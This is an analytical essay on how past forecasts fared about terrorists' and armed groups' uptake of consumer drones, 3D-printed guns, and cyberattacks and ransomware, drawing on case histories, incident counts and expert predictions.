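He was right about the technology, but RAND's judgement about the American homeland has held up better than his, because drone attacks there are still rare. The message argument explains why a terrorist might want a drone, but a gunman or a driver can also get worldwide attention without having to keep an aircraft flying.

RAND's study made no forecast about war zones, so it did not undershoot there, but a reader who took "niche threat" as a verdict on drones everywhere would have undershot by a wide margin. Insurgents face three of the five problems on RAND's list. They attack bases with guarded perimeters, want to hit several positions at once, and have to keep fighting for years. An analyst who had applied the same method to a war would therefore have found good reasons for rebels to want drones, with cost and complexity as the main obstacles. RAND's *Future Air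 and Missile Threats* (2002) had come closer to what happened. It warned that American soldiers might lose their long freedom from air attack because a global economy would make cruise missiles and armed drones cheaper and easier to get.

### The Islamic State's programme

Companies removed these obstacles when they began selling quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, to consumers. The manufacturer had already made the parts work together, which Gormley thought terrorists would lack the skill to do. In September 2013 a consumer drone crash-landed in front of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, at a campaign event, and in January 2015 a quadcopter crashed on the White House lawn, with no injuries in either case.

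The Islamic State first used drones for filming, and released aerial footage in its propaganda from mid-2014. Its first known killing with a drone was in October 2016, when a device hidden inside one exploded and killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reports that by the spring of 2017, about half a year later, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, the commander of US special operations forces, described a 24-hour period in early 2017 when about 70 drones flew and nearly halted the Iraqi army's advance. Soldiers could only fire at them with small arms.

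The preparation took longer than the rise. Rassler thinks careful planning probably began at least a year before the first killing. The group bought drones and components from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers set up companies in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh to help move money and equipment. A central bureaucracy then organised the manufacturing. A smaller group could have bought the same quadcopters but would have struggled to build such a fleet so quickly.

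The campaign killed relatively few people and faded as the group lost ground. Only seven sightings of its drones were reported for September 2017. The spring figures count bombings, so the two can't be compared directly, but the decline is obvious.

By then several analysts expected the method to spread. After the first killing, the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy wrote that it might be the start of a wave of similar incidents in the "months, years and decades ahead". The forecast was right that the method would spread, but a range that extends to decades is no help in deciding when to prepare. *Beyond the Buzz*, published in February 2017 by the private intelligence firm Stratfor, was bolder. It predicted drone attacks outside Iraq and Syria soon, partly because drones were so common in the West, though it said they might not be very deadly. It also said the technique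 would be hard to copy outside the group's core territory. The warning about the West came too early, and other armed groups did eventually copy the technique on a large scale.

### Lessons from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine made small attack drones more effective and gave many more people experience in using them. From 2023 the Russian and Ukrainian armies both relied heavily on first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera feed, often straight into the target. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a Reuters report, traces how some of this knowledge reached Mali, where Russia supports the government. A spokesman for Tuareg-led separatists there said that Ukrainians gave the group a 30-day course outside the country in 2023. About ten months later the separatists first used one-way attack drones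 in battle. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region.

But Ukraine can't be the whole explanation. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, first attacked with a drone in September 2023, around the time of the separatists' course. It dropped two bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded. Reuters could not establish whether JNIM benefited from the separatists' training. United Nations experts have reported that the Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its West African branches.

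### What the counts include

Several counts now show a steep rise, but they measure different things. The attack figures below come from ACLED unless the table names another source.

| Place and period | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| World, five years to 2025 | 469 | Non-state armed groups that attacked with a drone at least once |
| World, 2025 | 58 | Groups that did so for the first time |
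| Colombia, 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 1, 38 and 149 | Drone attacks |
| Colombia, 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 0, 61 and 333 | Drone attacks, according to the defence ministry |
| Latin America, 2018 to 21 August 2026 | About 670 | "Armed-drone events" |
| Four West African countries, 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 235 | Drone attacks by JNIM and the Malian separatists |

ACLED's worldwide figure includes insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, and a group that used one drone once counts as much as one that uses them every week. A country with many small militias, such as Myanmar, can raise the total a lot. ACLED says the number has grown exponentially since 2020, but judging by its own figures, the spread to new groups may have slowed. If nearly all of the other 411 groups began between 2021 and 2024, about 100 started each year, compared with 58 in 2025.

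Drone use within particular conflicts has kept rising. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives both sets of Colombian figures and reports that attacks spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The ministry counted more than twice as many attacks as ACLED in 2025, perhaps because the armed forces see incidents that never reach the press. Both series show the same trend, but a forecast of "at least 200 attacks in 2025" would have been right on one count and wrong on the other.

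Amaya gives the regional figure in *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*, a CNN report. More than 72 percent of the events since 2018 took place after the start of 2025. Events averaged roughly 25 a month in that period, compared with about 2 a month in the seven years before. Amaya doesn't say who flew the drones, and some may have belonged to governments. Haiti's security forces alone carried out 141 drone strike operations between March 2025 and January 2026.

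In West Africa, JNIM accounts for 187 of the 235 attacks, or about five a month since its failed first attempt, far below the Islamic State's pace in spring 2017. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can still threaten aircraft and fuel depots worth millions, so governments have to protect many more places than the rebels attack.

### Why Western cities differ

Few such attacks have occurred in the cities of western Europe and the United States, although anyone there can buy the same drones. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Tennessee and accused him of planning to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electricity substation in Nashville. The people he thought were his accomplices were undercover agents.

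The difference probably has more to do with the attacker's situation than with the drone. In a war, explosives are plentiful, fighters can practise in territory they control, and the enemy sits behind walls or in armoured vehicles. A small terrorist cell in a Western city would have to get explosives and test them without attracting the police. Explosives are a complement in the sense used earlier, and they are much harder to obtain there than the drone. The cell's likely targets are crowds in the open, which it could attack with a vehicle or a knife, so the switching condition is rarely met. A group planning a single attack also can't spread the effort of learning over hundreds of flights, as JNIM can.

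This does not mean cities are generally safe from armed drones. During a police raid in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025, a drone dropped a bomb aimed at officers, and a year later Ethiopian rebels reportedly used drones in an attack on Addis Ababa. In both places, the police or army were already fighting a large armed organisation. Better policing may also explain part of the Western record, but there are too few known plots to say how much.

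### Whether theory could have given a date

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues divide the pattern of early failure and later success into four phases and apply them to drones as follows.

| Phase | What happens | The case of drones |
|---|---|---|
| Early adoption | A group tries a technology and gets poor results | Aum Shinrikyo's helicopter, 1994 |
| Iteration | Companies improve the product for ordinary customers, and the group benefits | The plot against the Pentagon and the Capitol, 2011 |
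| Breakthrough | The group's success rate rises sharply | The Islamic State, from about 2014 |
| Competition | Companies and governments develop countermeasures, and each side adapts | 155 manufacturers of counter-drone systems by 2018 |

The curve describes the history well. Commercial drones did improve before the rise, and the warning against dismissing early failures applies to JNIM, whose first two bombs were duds.

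The curve doesn't show how long each phase lasts. The second example came 17 years after the first, and the breakthrough only about three years after that. Even with hindsight the breakthrough is hard to date, since the Islamic State was filming from drones in 2014 but did not kill anyone with one until 2016. An analyst in 2005 could have placed drones in the early adoption phase and still not known whether the next phase would come in two years, in twenty, or never. The curve is also based on technologies that succeeded. A weapon that terrorists tried and abandoned would look the same at first, so an analyst can't tell from an early failure whether the technology will eventually succeed.

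According to *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues in her book *Power to the People* that terrorists and rebels seldom use the most advanced technology. Instead, they find unexpected uses for products that are already widespread. They favour weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and effective. It also helps if a weapon is useful in many settings, works well with other new technologies, has symbolic power and can be put to surprising uses. Her historical cases are dynamite and the AK-47 rifle. Of 1,291 reported dynamite bombings, the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives.

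This list separates the aircraft in the early warnings from those that armed groups later used. A converted kit plane was neither simple nor easy to hide, and a cruise missile was not cheap. A consumer quadcopter meets nearly every condition. It works with phones and cheap cameras, and footage of its attacks makes effective propaganda. An analyst who had the list in 2013 could have picked out quadcopters three years before the Islamic State first killed with one. But the book came out in 2020, when the success of quadcopters was already well known, so this is a generous test of the list.

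The list sets no threshold for how many of the features a weapon needs or how cheap it must be. It also can't explain the difference between Mali and western Europe, because a quadcopter has the same features in both. Dynamite bombings clustered around the factories because supply was local, but drones are on sale almost everywhere, so where armed groups use them depends more on what they are fighting and what other weapons they have. RAND's method included both factors, but its estimates of cost and difficulty went out of date within a few years.

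None of the three approaches could have given a date for the rise. A comparison like RAND's, updated every year with the price and ease of use of consumer drones, would have shown the main obstacles shrinking. Early attacks in a particular war would have given a more specific warning. The Islamic State's drone use peaked within about half a year of its first drone killing, and Colombia went from one attack to 149 in two years. But drone use took off in both conflicts, so they can't show how often a first attack isn't followed by a rise. Early attacks also wouldn't have let an analyst in 2017 predict how long other wars would take to follow. ACLED counted only one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, more than six years after the Islamic State had shown in Iraq and Syria what an ordinary quadcopter could do.

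## 3D-printed guns

A 3D printer builds plastic objects layer by layer from a digital file. On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, an American group run by a law student named Cody Wilson, released the files for a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The files were soon available nearly everywhere, but factory-made guns are easier to get in some countries than in others. An American can usually buy one easily, while a would-be attacker in Britain or a new rebel group in Myanmar may struggle to get one. Printed guns are therefore a good test of how much uptake depends on the available alternatives.

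### The warnings of 2013

Within a week, two Mail on Sunday journalists had printed the pistol and carried its parts onto a Eurostar train in London. *Printing Terror*, a Combating Terrorism Center study of far-right extremists, recounts the reaction. Lord West, a former British security minister, said "this is going to be a real problem". Some politicians and reporters warned of hijacked planes, and NBC News asked readers to imagine an assassin in the same room as President Obama.

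In the United States, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed a ban. He said that a terrorist, a felon, a spousal abuser or someone mentally ill could "essentially open a gun factory in their garage", according to Peteritas in the magazine Governing. In a press release quoted by MintPress News, he said that the printing technology should be "widely available within three years". Homeland Security warned in a memo of "unqualified gun seekers" and concluded that "limiting access may be impossible", according to A&E.

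In the BBC's 2013 article *Working gun made with 3D printer*, Victoria Baines of the cybercrime centre at Europol, the European Union's police agency, said that criminals were for now more likely to get guns by traditional routes, though this could change as printing became easier and cheaper. Later that year, The New York Times reported that European police thought violence with printed guns was "just a matter of time".

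The police were also primed to see printed guns. In October 2013, Greater Manchester Police announced that they had found parts of one in a raid on a gang and called the find "a really significant discovery", according to Dezeen's *3D-printed gun trigger found by Greater Manchester police*. But the pieces probably belonged to a 3D printer, according to Steadman (2013) in *3D-printed gun seized in Manchester is actually spare printer parts*.

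### What the counts include

Official figures often combine several kinds of weapon. The first three in this table follow a typology that *Printing Terror* uses.

| Type | What it is | Printed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully printed gun | Almost all plastic, and generally less reliable than a factory-made gun | Yes |
| Hybrid | Printed parts combined with unregulated metal ones | Partly |
| Printed frame with factory parts | The most reliable type with printed parts, popular in the United States | Partly |
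| Kit gun | A gun that the owner assembles from a commercial kit | Usually not |
| Conversion device | A small part that makes a semi-automatic gun fire automatically | Sometimes |

All five usually lack a serial number, so American officials group them as "privately made firearms". The press often calls them "ghost guns".

Counts can also mix guns with loose parts. In October 2026, New Zealand police said they had seized "over 300 firearms, parts, and ammunition" from an address in Canterbury. Their statement, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026), lists only five working printed guns. News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026) reports that a national operation seized 67 illegal firearms and 1,489 printed parts the same week, but doesn't say how many of the 67 were printed.

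### Halle and the European cases

On 9 October 2019 Stephan Balliet, a German neo-Nazi, tried to break into a synagogue in Halle. When the door held, he shot a passer-by dead and then killed a man in a Turkish restaurant. He had written that he wanted to prove the "viability" of improvised weapons. Printing contributed very little to the attack, though people often cite it as the first terrorist attack with printed guns. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, his main gun had one small, cosmetic printed part. HSToday reports that investigators called the printed parts "non-essential". Five of his six guns were homemade, mostly from metal and wood, and his weapons jammed three times.

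Balliet's attack led to two opposite forecasts. A researcher at a London centre for the study of radicalisation told 3D Printing Industry that the far right would come to see it as a failure. Balliet said during the attack that he had proved "how absurd improvised weapons are". Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues, applying their four-phase adoption curve, warned instead that early failures often come before proficiency.

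Interest has grown since then, as they expected. *Printing Terror* found 35 far-right cases worldwide between January 2017 and June 2024, with four in 2020 and 11 in 2023. A 2026 report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons*, counts at least 52 extremist incidents up to August 2025. But most of this falls short of uptake. In 12 of the 35 far-right cases, the suspects had only the digital files, and the two killings in Halle are the only deaths the study clearly ties to an attacker with printed gun parts. The breakthrough predicted by the curve hasn't happened yet.

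The number of cases in a country also depends on its laws. Britain had nine of the 35, more than any other country, but three involved only files, which British prosecutors can treat as material for terrorism. In another case, a court convicted a man who had failed to make anything resembling a gun.

Criminals also make and sell printed guns. In January 2024 Belgian police arrested the suspected leader of a network that sold them and seized seven fully printed weapons, along with 24 conventional ones. The Brussels Times' *3D printed weapons* describes a workshop in Leuven that allegedly supplied gangs in Marseille. The National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed* reports that a British court jailed the maker of a printed sub-machine gun for 13 years and eight months. Dutch police found that the supply was still small compared with conventional guns, although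 seizures were rising, according to *Dutch Police Confirm Increase in 3D Printed Guns*. In December 2026 a German police union also warned of a rise, according to *Polizeigewerkschaft warnt vor 3D-gedruckten Waffen* (2026).

The price of conventional guns helps explain why the supply of printed ones is small. In Prothom Alo's *Europe's police keep wary eye on threat from 3D-printed guns*, the researcher Rajan Basra says a Kalashnikov costs between 500 and 1,500 euros on the French black market. *Printing Terror* puts the black-market price of the most popular printed gun at $1,500 to $3,000 in several places. Anyone who can buy the rifle has little reason to buy the printed gun. Making a printed gun costs much less than buying one, but the maker has to learn how and may end up with a gun that jams.

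But buying the rifle requires criminal contacts. Jihadist networks in Europe have generally had them, which may be why they came late to printing. Elkind (2026) found two jihadist cases in Europe and North America in the autumn of 2025 and judged that printed weapons were still supplementary or experimental for such groups. By contrast, far-right activists accounted for 11 of the 12 recent European seizures Basra examined. A lone extremist who knows no arms dealers can't buy the cheap rifle, so the switching condition is much easier to meet.

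### Myanmar

After Myanmar's military coup of February 2021, opponents of the junta formed new armed groups. ACLED notes that many older ethnic armies run their own weapons factories and trade for arms, while the new groups had to rely on the older ones' generosity or make their own guns. The new groups printed some of these guns. The Diplomat's *The Impact of Technological Weapons in the Myanmar Conflict* (2025) describes workshops in apartment blocks and in the jungle, and calls the groups' use of printed guns the first in an active combat zone.

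The rebels used these guns mainly to ambush police stations and military bases and seize factory-made weapons. They also used them for training and at checkpoints. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Anti-Junta Rebels Resort to 3D-Printed Weapons in Myanmar*, the rebels preferred factory-made guns when they could get them. Chechen fighters had done much the same with homemade submachine guns in their wars with Russia. For such groups, the switching condition may hold only until a successful ambush gives them factory-made guns.

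Recorded use of printed guns was modest even under severe scarcity. The Diplomat counts at least 21 reported incidents between 2021 and July 2024, and the junta seized caches of 60 and 30 printed guns. In one offensive in late 2023, resistance groups used drones to drop more than 25,000 bombs on military bases. These figures measure different things, and incident counts leave out routine use, such as a guard carrying a printed gun at a checkpoint. Still, The Diplomat also concludes that printed guns were secondary to drones. Drones let the rebels do something they couldn't do before, while printed guns were a poorer version of a weapon they already knew.

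### The United States

Printed guns appear in the United States even though the country already has close to 400 million guns, by an estimate that ProPublica cites. This suggests that scarcity is not the whole explanation. The most widely quoted figures, however, cover more than printed guns.

The main national source is *Privately Made Firearms*, published by ATF, the federal agency that traces guns recovered in crimes. Its total includes kit guns, printed guns and conversion devices, and ATF's system could not properly record which items were printed until August 2024. Everytown (2025), a gun-control group, collects separate figures on printed guns from city police. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) gives the latest figures for New York, and ABC News gives Baltimore's.

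| Count | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Privately made firearms traced, whole country (ATF) | 1,629 in 2017 | 27,490 in 2023 |
| Conversion devices traced, whole country (ATF) | 658 in 2019 | 5,816 in 2023 |
| Printed guns recovered, 20 cities (Everytown) | 32 in 2020 | 325 in 2024 |
| Ghost guns seized, New York, to 10 August (Kriegstein) | 304 in 2024 | 199 in 2026 |
| Ghost guns recovered, Baltimore (ABC News) | More than 500 in 2022 | 309 in 2024 |

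The national total barely changed between 2022 and 2023, going from 27,232 to 27,490, but the number of conversion devices nearly doubled, from 2,924 to 5,816. If the total includes all of these devices, as ATF assumes in its percentages, the number of other items fell 11 percent, from 24,308 to 21,674. A federal rule that brought many kits under gun law took effect in August 2022. Everytown reports that recoveries of one leading maker's kit guns fell 43 percent between 2022 and 2024.

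Printed guns were rising at the same time. A New York police spokesperson told Kriegstein that they were still rising in 2026, although ghost guns overall were well below their 2024 level. Anyone using the ghost-gun figure to track printed guns would have wrongly concluded that they were declining.

Privately made firearms, including 3D-printed guns, remain a small part of American gun crime. Writing for a gun-rights group, Weingarten (2025) calculates in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* that they made up 5.4 percent of all firearm traces in 2023. Four ordinary manufacturers made 55 percent of the crime guns in Everytown's 2024 data.

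One forecast is too recent to judge. In The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025), Nick Suplina of Everytown said that recoveries of printed guns in some cities were "doubling or tripling year over year", much as ghost guns once had. The average across the 20 cities was slightly lower, at about 79 percent a year. His comparison is reasonable, since recoveries of printed guns grew tenfold in four years and ATF's ghost gun total grew almost twelvefold between 2017 and 2021. But ATF's total then levelled off, so the comparison doesn't show how far printed guns will rise. Ghost gun kits came from companies that governments could regulate and sue, whereas a digital file is much harder to withdraw. But part of both rises probably came from police learning to recognise the weapons.

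### How much scarcity explains

Scarcity explains much about where people use printed guns. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, says in WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) that growth has been fastest in the American jurisdictions with the strongest gun laws. In New York City, the number of printed guns recovered at crime scenes rose from 33 in 2023 to 123 in 2024.

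Guns can also be hard for some people to get in a country where they are common. *Printing Terror* describes Ryan Scott Bradford, an American who had called online for the mass murder of Jews and could not legally own a gun because of a burglary conviction. Others may be able to pass a background check but want no record of the purchase. In 17 of the study's cases, the suspects wanted printed guns as an alternative to conventional ones.

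Scarcity explains the other cases less well. In at least six of the 23 cases in which someone clearly tried to make or buy a printed gun, the suspects already had conventional firearms. One was an American soldier who could have bought more legally. Balliet also had a factory-made gun and knew that his homemade ones might fail, but he wanted to show other extremists that homemade guns worked. A Finnish cell posed with printed guns in front of a swastika flag. This is the fascination with a weapon that Dolnik found in the most innovative terrorist groups. However, the study covers only the far right, so it can't show whether ideology makes far-right extremists more likely than other extremists to print guns.

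Scarcity can't explain the timing either. Britain banned almost all handguns after a school massacre in 1996, so guns were already scarce there when the first printed pistol appeared, yet only two of the 35 far-right cases worldwide came before 2020. In March 2020, designers released a semi-automatic gun for people in countries with strict laws, and that gun or one of its variants featured in at least 15 of the 23 attempts. Printers had also become cheaper, but the dominance of one design suggests that its quality mattered a great deal.

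That design came from a hobbyist community. Most of its members live in the United States and act legally. They test designs, write instructions and answer questions, and some helped Myanmar's rebels solve technical problems. This support is close to a complement to the design files, because a file is of little use to a beginner who can't get it to work. Many of the community's leading figures have condemned extremists' use of printed guns, but they can't control who downloads the files.

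Uptake probably rose when it did mainly because of better designs and help from hobbyists. Scarcity explains much of where it rose, and ideology helps explain why some people chose a printed gun even though they had a better one.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Schumer's three-year horizon ended in 2016. Printers did become cheap and common, but few criminals or extremists had used them to make guns by then. *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023*, a trade-press count, found 342 arrests worldwide between 2013 and mid-2024, about 60 percent of them in the last 18 months of that period. Anyone who expected criminal use to become common as soon as printers did would have been several years too early.

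Sceptics also got the timing wrong. In the late 2010s, The Outline's *The 3D printed gun scare never actualized* treated the matter as largely over, shortly before cases began to climb. Europol's forecast has held up best, because Europol specified what would have to change before criminals switched to printed guns. But neither Europol nor the police who thought violence was only a matter of time gave a date.

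The warnings were less accurate about who would use the guns. Hijackers have not taken them up. UNIDIR links production mainly to organised crime and drug trafficking, and says that printed guns are still a marginal part of the illegal arms trade. Schumer was right to include felons on his list, but he left out rebels, who were the first to use printed guns in a war.

Officials had focused on the 2013 pistol's unusual feature, that a metal detector might miss it. Most later users cared more about having a working gun that no shop had recorded, so they chose designs with metal parts. In November 2021, according to ATF, police made the first documented seizure of a working printed gun that a certified metal detector could not find. It belonged to a Wisconsin felon suspected of trading guns for methamphetamine.

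The feared assassination may have come eleven years late, in December 2024, when a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The shooting happened on a Manhattan street, where the killer did not have to get past a metal detector. Police said the man they accused had a political motive and had used a printed gun and silencer.

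## Cyberterrorism and ransomware

American officials began warning in the mid-1990s that hackers working for terrorists or hostile states could paralyse the country. No such attack has happened. Over the same period, criminals turned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, into a business worth close to a billion dollars a year. Two researchers described the method in 1996, but criminals made little money from it until they had a safe way to collect payment. Both threats depend on breaking into computers, so the difference in uptake comes mostly from what the attackers wanted and whether hacking could get it.

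### Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Forecasters have compared cyberattacks to Pearl Harbor since at least 1995, when Ronald Gove, who worked for a defence contractor, told the magazine Computerworld that the United States was "facing an electronic Pearl Harbor", according to a database of predictions at Elon University. *Warfare in the Information Age*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Senator Sam Nunn speculated about such an attack in 1996. Jamie Gorelick, a deputy attorney general, was more definite and told a Senate hearing that there would be "a cyber equivalent of Pearl Harbor at some point", The Independent reports. In January 1997 a Pentagon advisory panel warned that such an attack might come one day and asked for $3 billion over five years to prepare, according to Government Executive (1997).

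Unlike these warnings, the prediction in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005) had a deadline. In autumn 2004, Pew asked 1,286 technology experts and other interested people whether at least one "devastating attack" would hit the information network or the country's power grid within ten years. Two-thirds agreed and 11 percent disagreed. A few months later, Richard Clarke, the former White House official, published "futuristic fiction" in which devastating cyberattacks took place in 2008. Mueller includes it in his list of terror predictions, though a fictional scenario is not really a forecast.

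The best-known warning came in October 2012 from Leon Panetta, the defence secretary. He said in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012) that an "aggressor nation or extremist group" could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate city water supplies or shut down the power grid across much of the country. Several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a phrase he had already used many times, according to Garamone (2012) in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*. He accepted that criminal hackers were a real threat but called attacks by states and extremists the "even greater danger". He gave no date or probability. He was also urging Congress to pass a stalled cybersecurity bill at the time.

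The clearest question came from Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), which asked whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have done "widespread harm" to a country's security and ability to defend itself. Widespread harm meant significant loss of life or losses of tens of billions of dollars. Of 1,642 respondents, 61 percent said yes.

The 61 percent is the share of respondents who said yes, not the probability of the event. If everyone who said yes thought the chance was 60 percent, and everyone who said no thought it was 40 percent, the average forecast would be 0.61 × 0.6 + 0.39 × 0.4, or about 52 percent.

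### The case for the truck bomb

In 1998 George Smith argued in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the scenarios in these warnings were still hypothetical. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning explained why they might remain so.

In her testimony to Congress, *Cyberterrorism*, Denning (2000) counted an attack as cyberterrorism only if it was politically motivated and hurt people or property, or at least did enough harm to cause fear. She agreed that important systems were vulnerable. A 1997 Pentagon exercise had found weaknesses in the power grid and emergency telephone systems that an enemy could exploit with tools freely available on the internet. But an attack also needs someone both able and willing to carry it out. Terrorists wanted to cause violence but seemed to lack the skills, and the hackers who had them generally didn't want to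 cause violence or severe economic harm.

Denning then compared hacking with terrorists' existing methods. A hacker can attack from far away and stay anonymous, with no explosives to handle and no suicide mission. But computer systems are complex, so the damage is hard to control, and an attack that injures nobody has less emotional effect. Hacking also takes knowledge and skill, which terrorists have little reason to acquire unless their old methods stop working. She concluded that the truck bomb was a much greater threat "for now" than the logic bomb, which is malicious code set to run at a particular time or after a particular event.

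In 1999, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School estimated that a group starting from scratch would need six to ten years before it could cause mass disruption, though some groups might get there sooner or hire outsiders. The following year they ran a simulation based on the war in Chechnya, with participants who had belonged to violent groups, including the Tamil Tigers and Colombia's FARC. Denning's SSRC essay *Is Cyber Terror Next?* reports that the players authorised only one cyberattack, against the Russian stock exchange, which they thought would hurt the elite and spare most ordinary Russians. They ruled out wider disruption because it might turn the public against them. The sample was tiny, but it suggests that some violent groups would have limited use for mass disruption even if they could cause it.

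Denning expected purely electronic violence to be "at least a few years" away. She thought terrorists who had grown up with computers might see more potential in it. *From Car Bombs to Logic Bombs*, an article from the same year, predicted that terrorist groups would add information attacks to their methods as young people with computer skills joined them.

Thomas Rid, a scholar of war, made a broader argument that covered states. *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (Rid, 2012) defined cyber war as a potentially lethal, instrumental and political act of force carried out through malicious code. Rid argued that no cyber war had ever met that definition and that one was unlikely to. His hardest case was Stuxnet, a computer worm that had sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. According to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly (2012), he accepted that Stuxnet was an escalation but thought it also showed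 how difficult such attacks were, because its makers needed excellent intelligence and probably a lot of money.

Much of this depends on the definition of war. Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place* that an act of war requires force but need not be lethal. On his view, a state that uses code to wreck another country's machinery may have committed an act of war even if nobody dies.

### The record of terrorists and states

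No terrorist group has killed anyone by hacking alone, as far as public records show. Some groups have used hacking to support ordinary violence. Denning described how the Provisional IRA hired hackers to find the home addresses of police and intelligence officers, whom it planned to kill if the British government didn't meet its terms for a ceasefire. In 2015 a hacker from Kosovo stole the details of about 1,300 American military and government staff, and the Islamic State published them as a list of targets. That year, a group calling itself the CyberCaliphate forced the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. French investigators later linked Russian hackers to the attack, which had seemed to be the most disruptive terrorist hack so far.

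The prediction about younger recruits has overshot, at least for destructive attacks. Someone who was ten in 2000 is now about 36. Terrorist groups have plenty of members who grew up with the internet, but they use it mainly for propaganda, recruitment and communication.

States have done much more damage.

| Attack | Main effect | Suspected attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges, by one estimate | United States and Israel |
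| Shamoon, 2012 | Wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company | Iran |
| Ukrainian power cut, December 2015 | Cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours | Russia |
| Ukrainian power cut, December 2016 | Cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour | Russia |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Wiped computers around the world, at a cost of about $10 billion | Russia |

These attacks confirmed part of the early warnings. Stuxnet destroyed physical equipment, and hackers twice cut off electricity in Ukraine. Panetta was right to worry about an "aggressor nation", but his warning about extremist groups has not come true. The power cuts were also far milder than those in his scenario, partly because Ukrainian engineers could restore the supply by hand.

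The 2004 survey's forecast is nearly impossible to score because the survey never defined "devastating". Respondents quoted in Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* understood the word differently. One thought a devastating attack had already happened several times, in the form of viruses and worms. Another saw one every six to twelve months. A third disagreed with the forecast, assuming that "devastating" meant something like a day without the internet. Anyone who expected a long blackout of the American grid was wrong. The first cyberattack to cut power in Ukraine came 14 months after the deadline.

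NotPetya came closest to meeting the 2014 definition. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, short of the "tens of billions" required. The harm to companies was also clearer than the harm to Ukraine's ability to defend itself. If no attack met the definition, a forecast of 52 percent scores 0.27, slightly worse than a coin toss, and a respondent who was certain of a yes scores 1.

Rid's forecast has held up better than Panetta's warning, and Denning's comparison also applies to states. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have cut off power to millions of Ukrainians for far longer than Russian hackers ever did. A government that is openly at war and can bomb a power station has little reason to rely on hacking. Sabotage by hacking is more attractive when a state wants to do damage without starting a war, as with Stuxnet.

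Defence may partly explain why the United States saw so few major cyberattacks, since the Pentagon was spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity by 2012. But Panetta also said that intruders had already got into some control systems for American infrastructure. If so, at least some attackers had an opportunity to do damage and held back. Many respondents to the 2014 survey expected this restraint because they thought rival powers would fear retaliation.

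### How ransomware became a business

Denning assumed that skilled hackers had little reason to cause serious disruption. Ransomware gave them one by letting them charge victims to undo the damage.

The first known ransomware, the AIDS Trojan of 1989, reached its victims on floppy disks sent by post. It scrambled the names of their files and told them to send money to a post office box in Panama. The attempt failed because the key for undoing the damage was inside the program, where experts could find it. Adam Young and Moti Yung, then at Columbia University, worked out how an attacker could keep the key out of the victim's reach. In *Cryptovirology*, an article in Communications of the ACM, they recall presenting the idea at a conference in 1996 and suggesting that the attacker could demand electronic money.

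Many experts were unimpressed. Some told Young and Yung that no victim would ever pay, or that the attacker would gain no more than by deleting the victim's hard drive. When the two published a book on the subject in 2004, a writer of books on computer viruses said it was of "little practical use" to people who studied malicious software seriously.

The sceptics' doubts were reasonable at the time, because criminals had no good way to collect the money. *The ransomware saga*, a history by the security company Kaspersky, notes that the electronic money in the 1996 proposal did not yet exist. In the late 2000s, extortionists used cruder programs that blocked the screen. Other criminals sold fake antivirus software by credit card, but that trade collapsed abruptly in 2011 when card companies cracked down.

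A payment system matters so much because it affects how much of every ransom the gang receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang spends $30,000 to infect 10,000 computers, and 3 percent of the victims send $300 each, for a total of $90,000. If banks and card companies block or reverse 80 percent of that, the gang receives $18,000 and loses $12,000. If 90 percent gets through, the gang receives $81,000 and makes $51,000 from the same software and the same victims.

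Bitcoin, launched in 2009, let a victim in one country send a stranger in another a payment that no bank could stop or reverse. Earlier digital currencies, such as Liberty Reserve, were run by companies that the authorities could close, and American prosecutors closed Liberty Reserve in May 2013. CryptoLocker appeared four months later and was the first ransomware to make large sums with strong encryption and Bitcoin, though it also accepted prepaid vouchers. By one estimate, its victims paid $27 million in two months.

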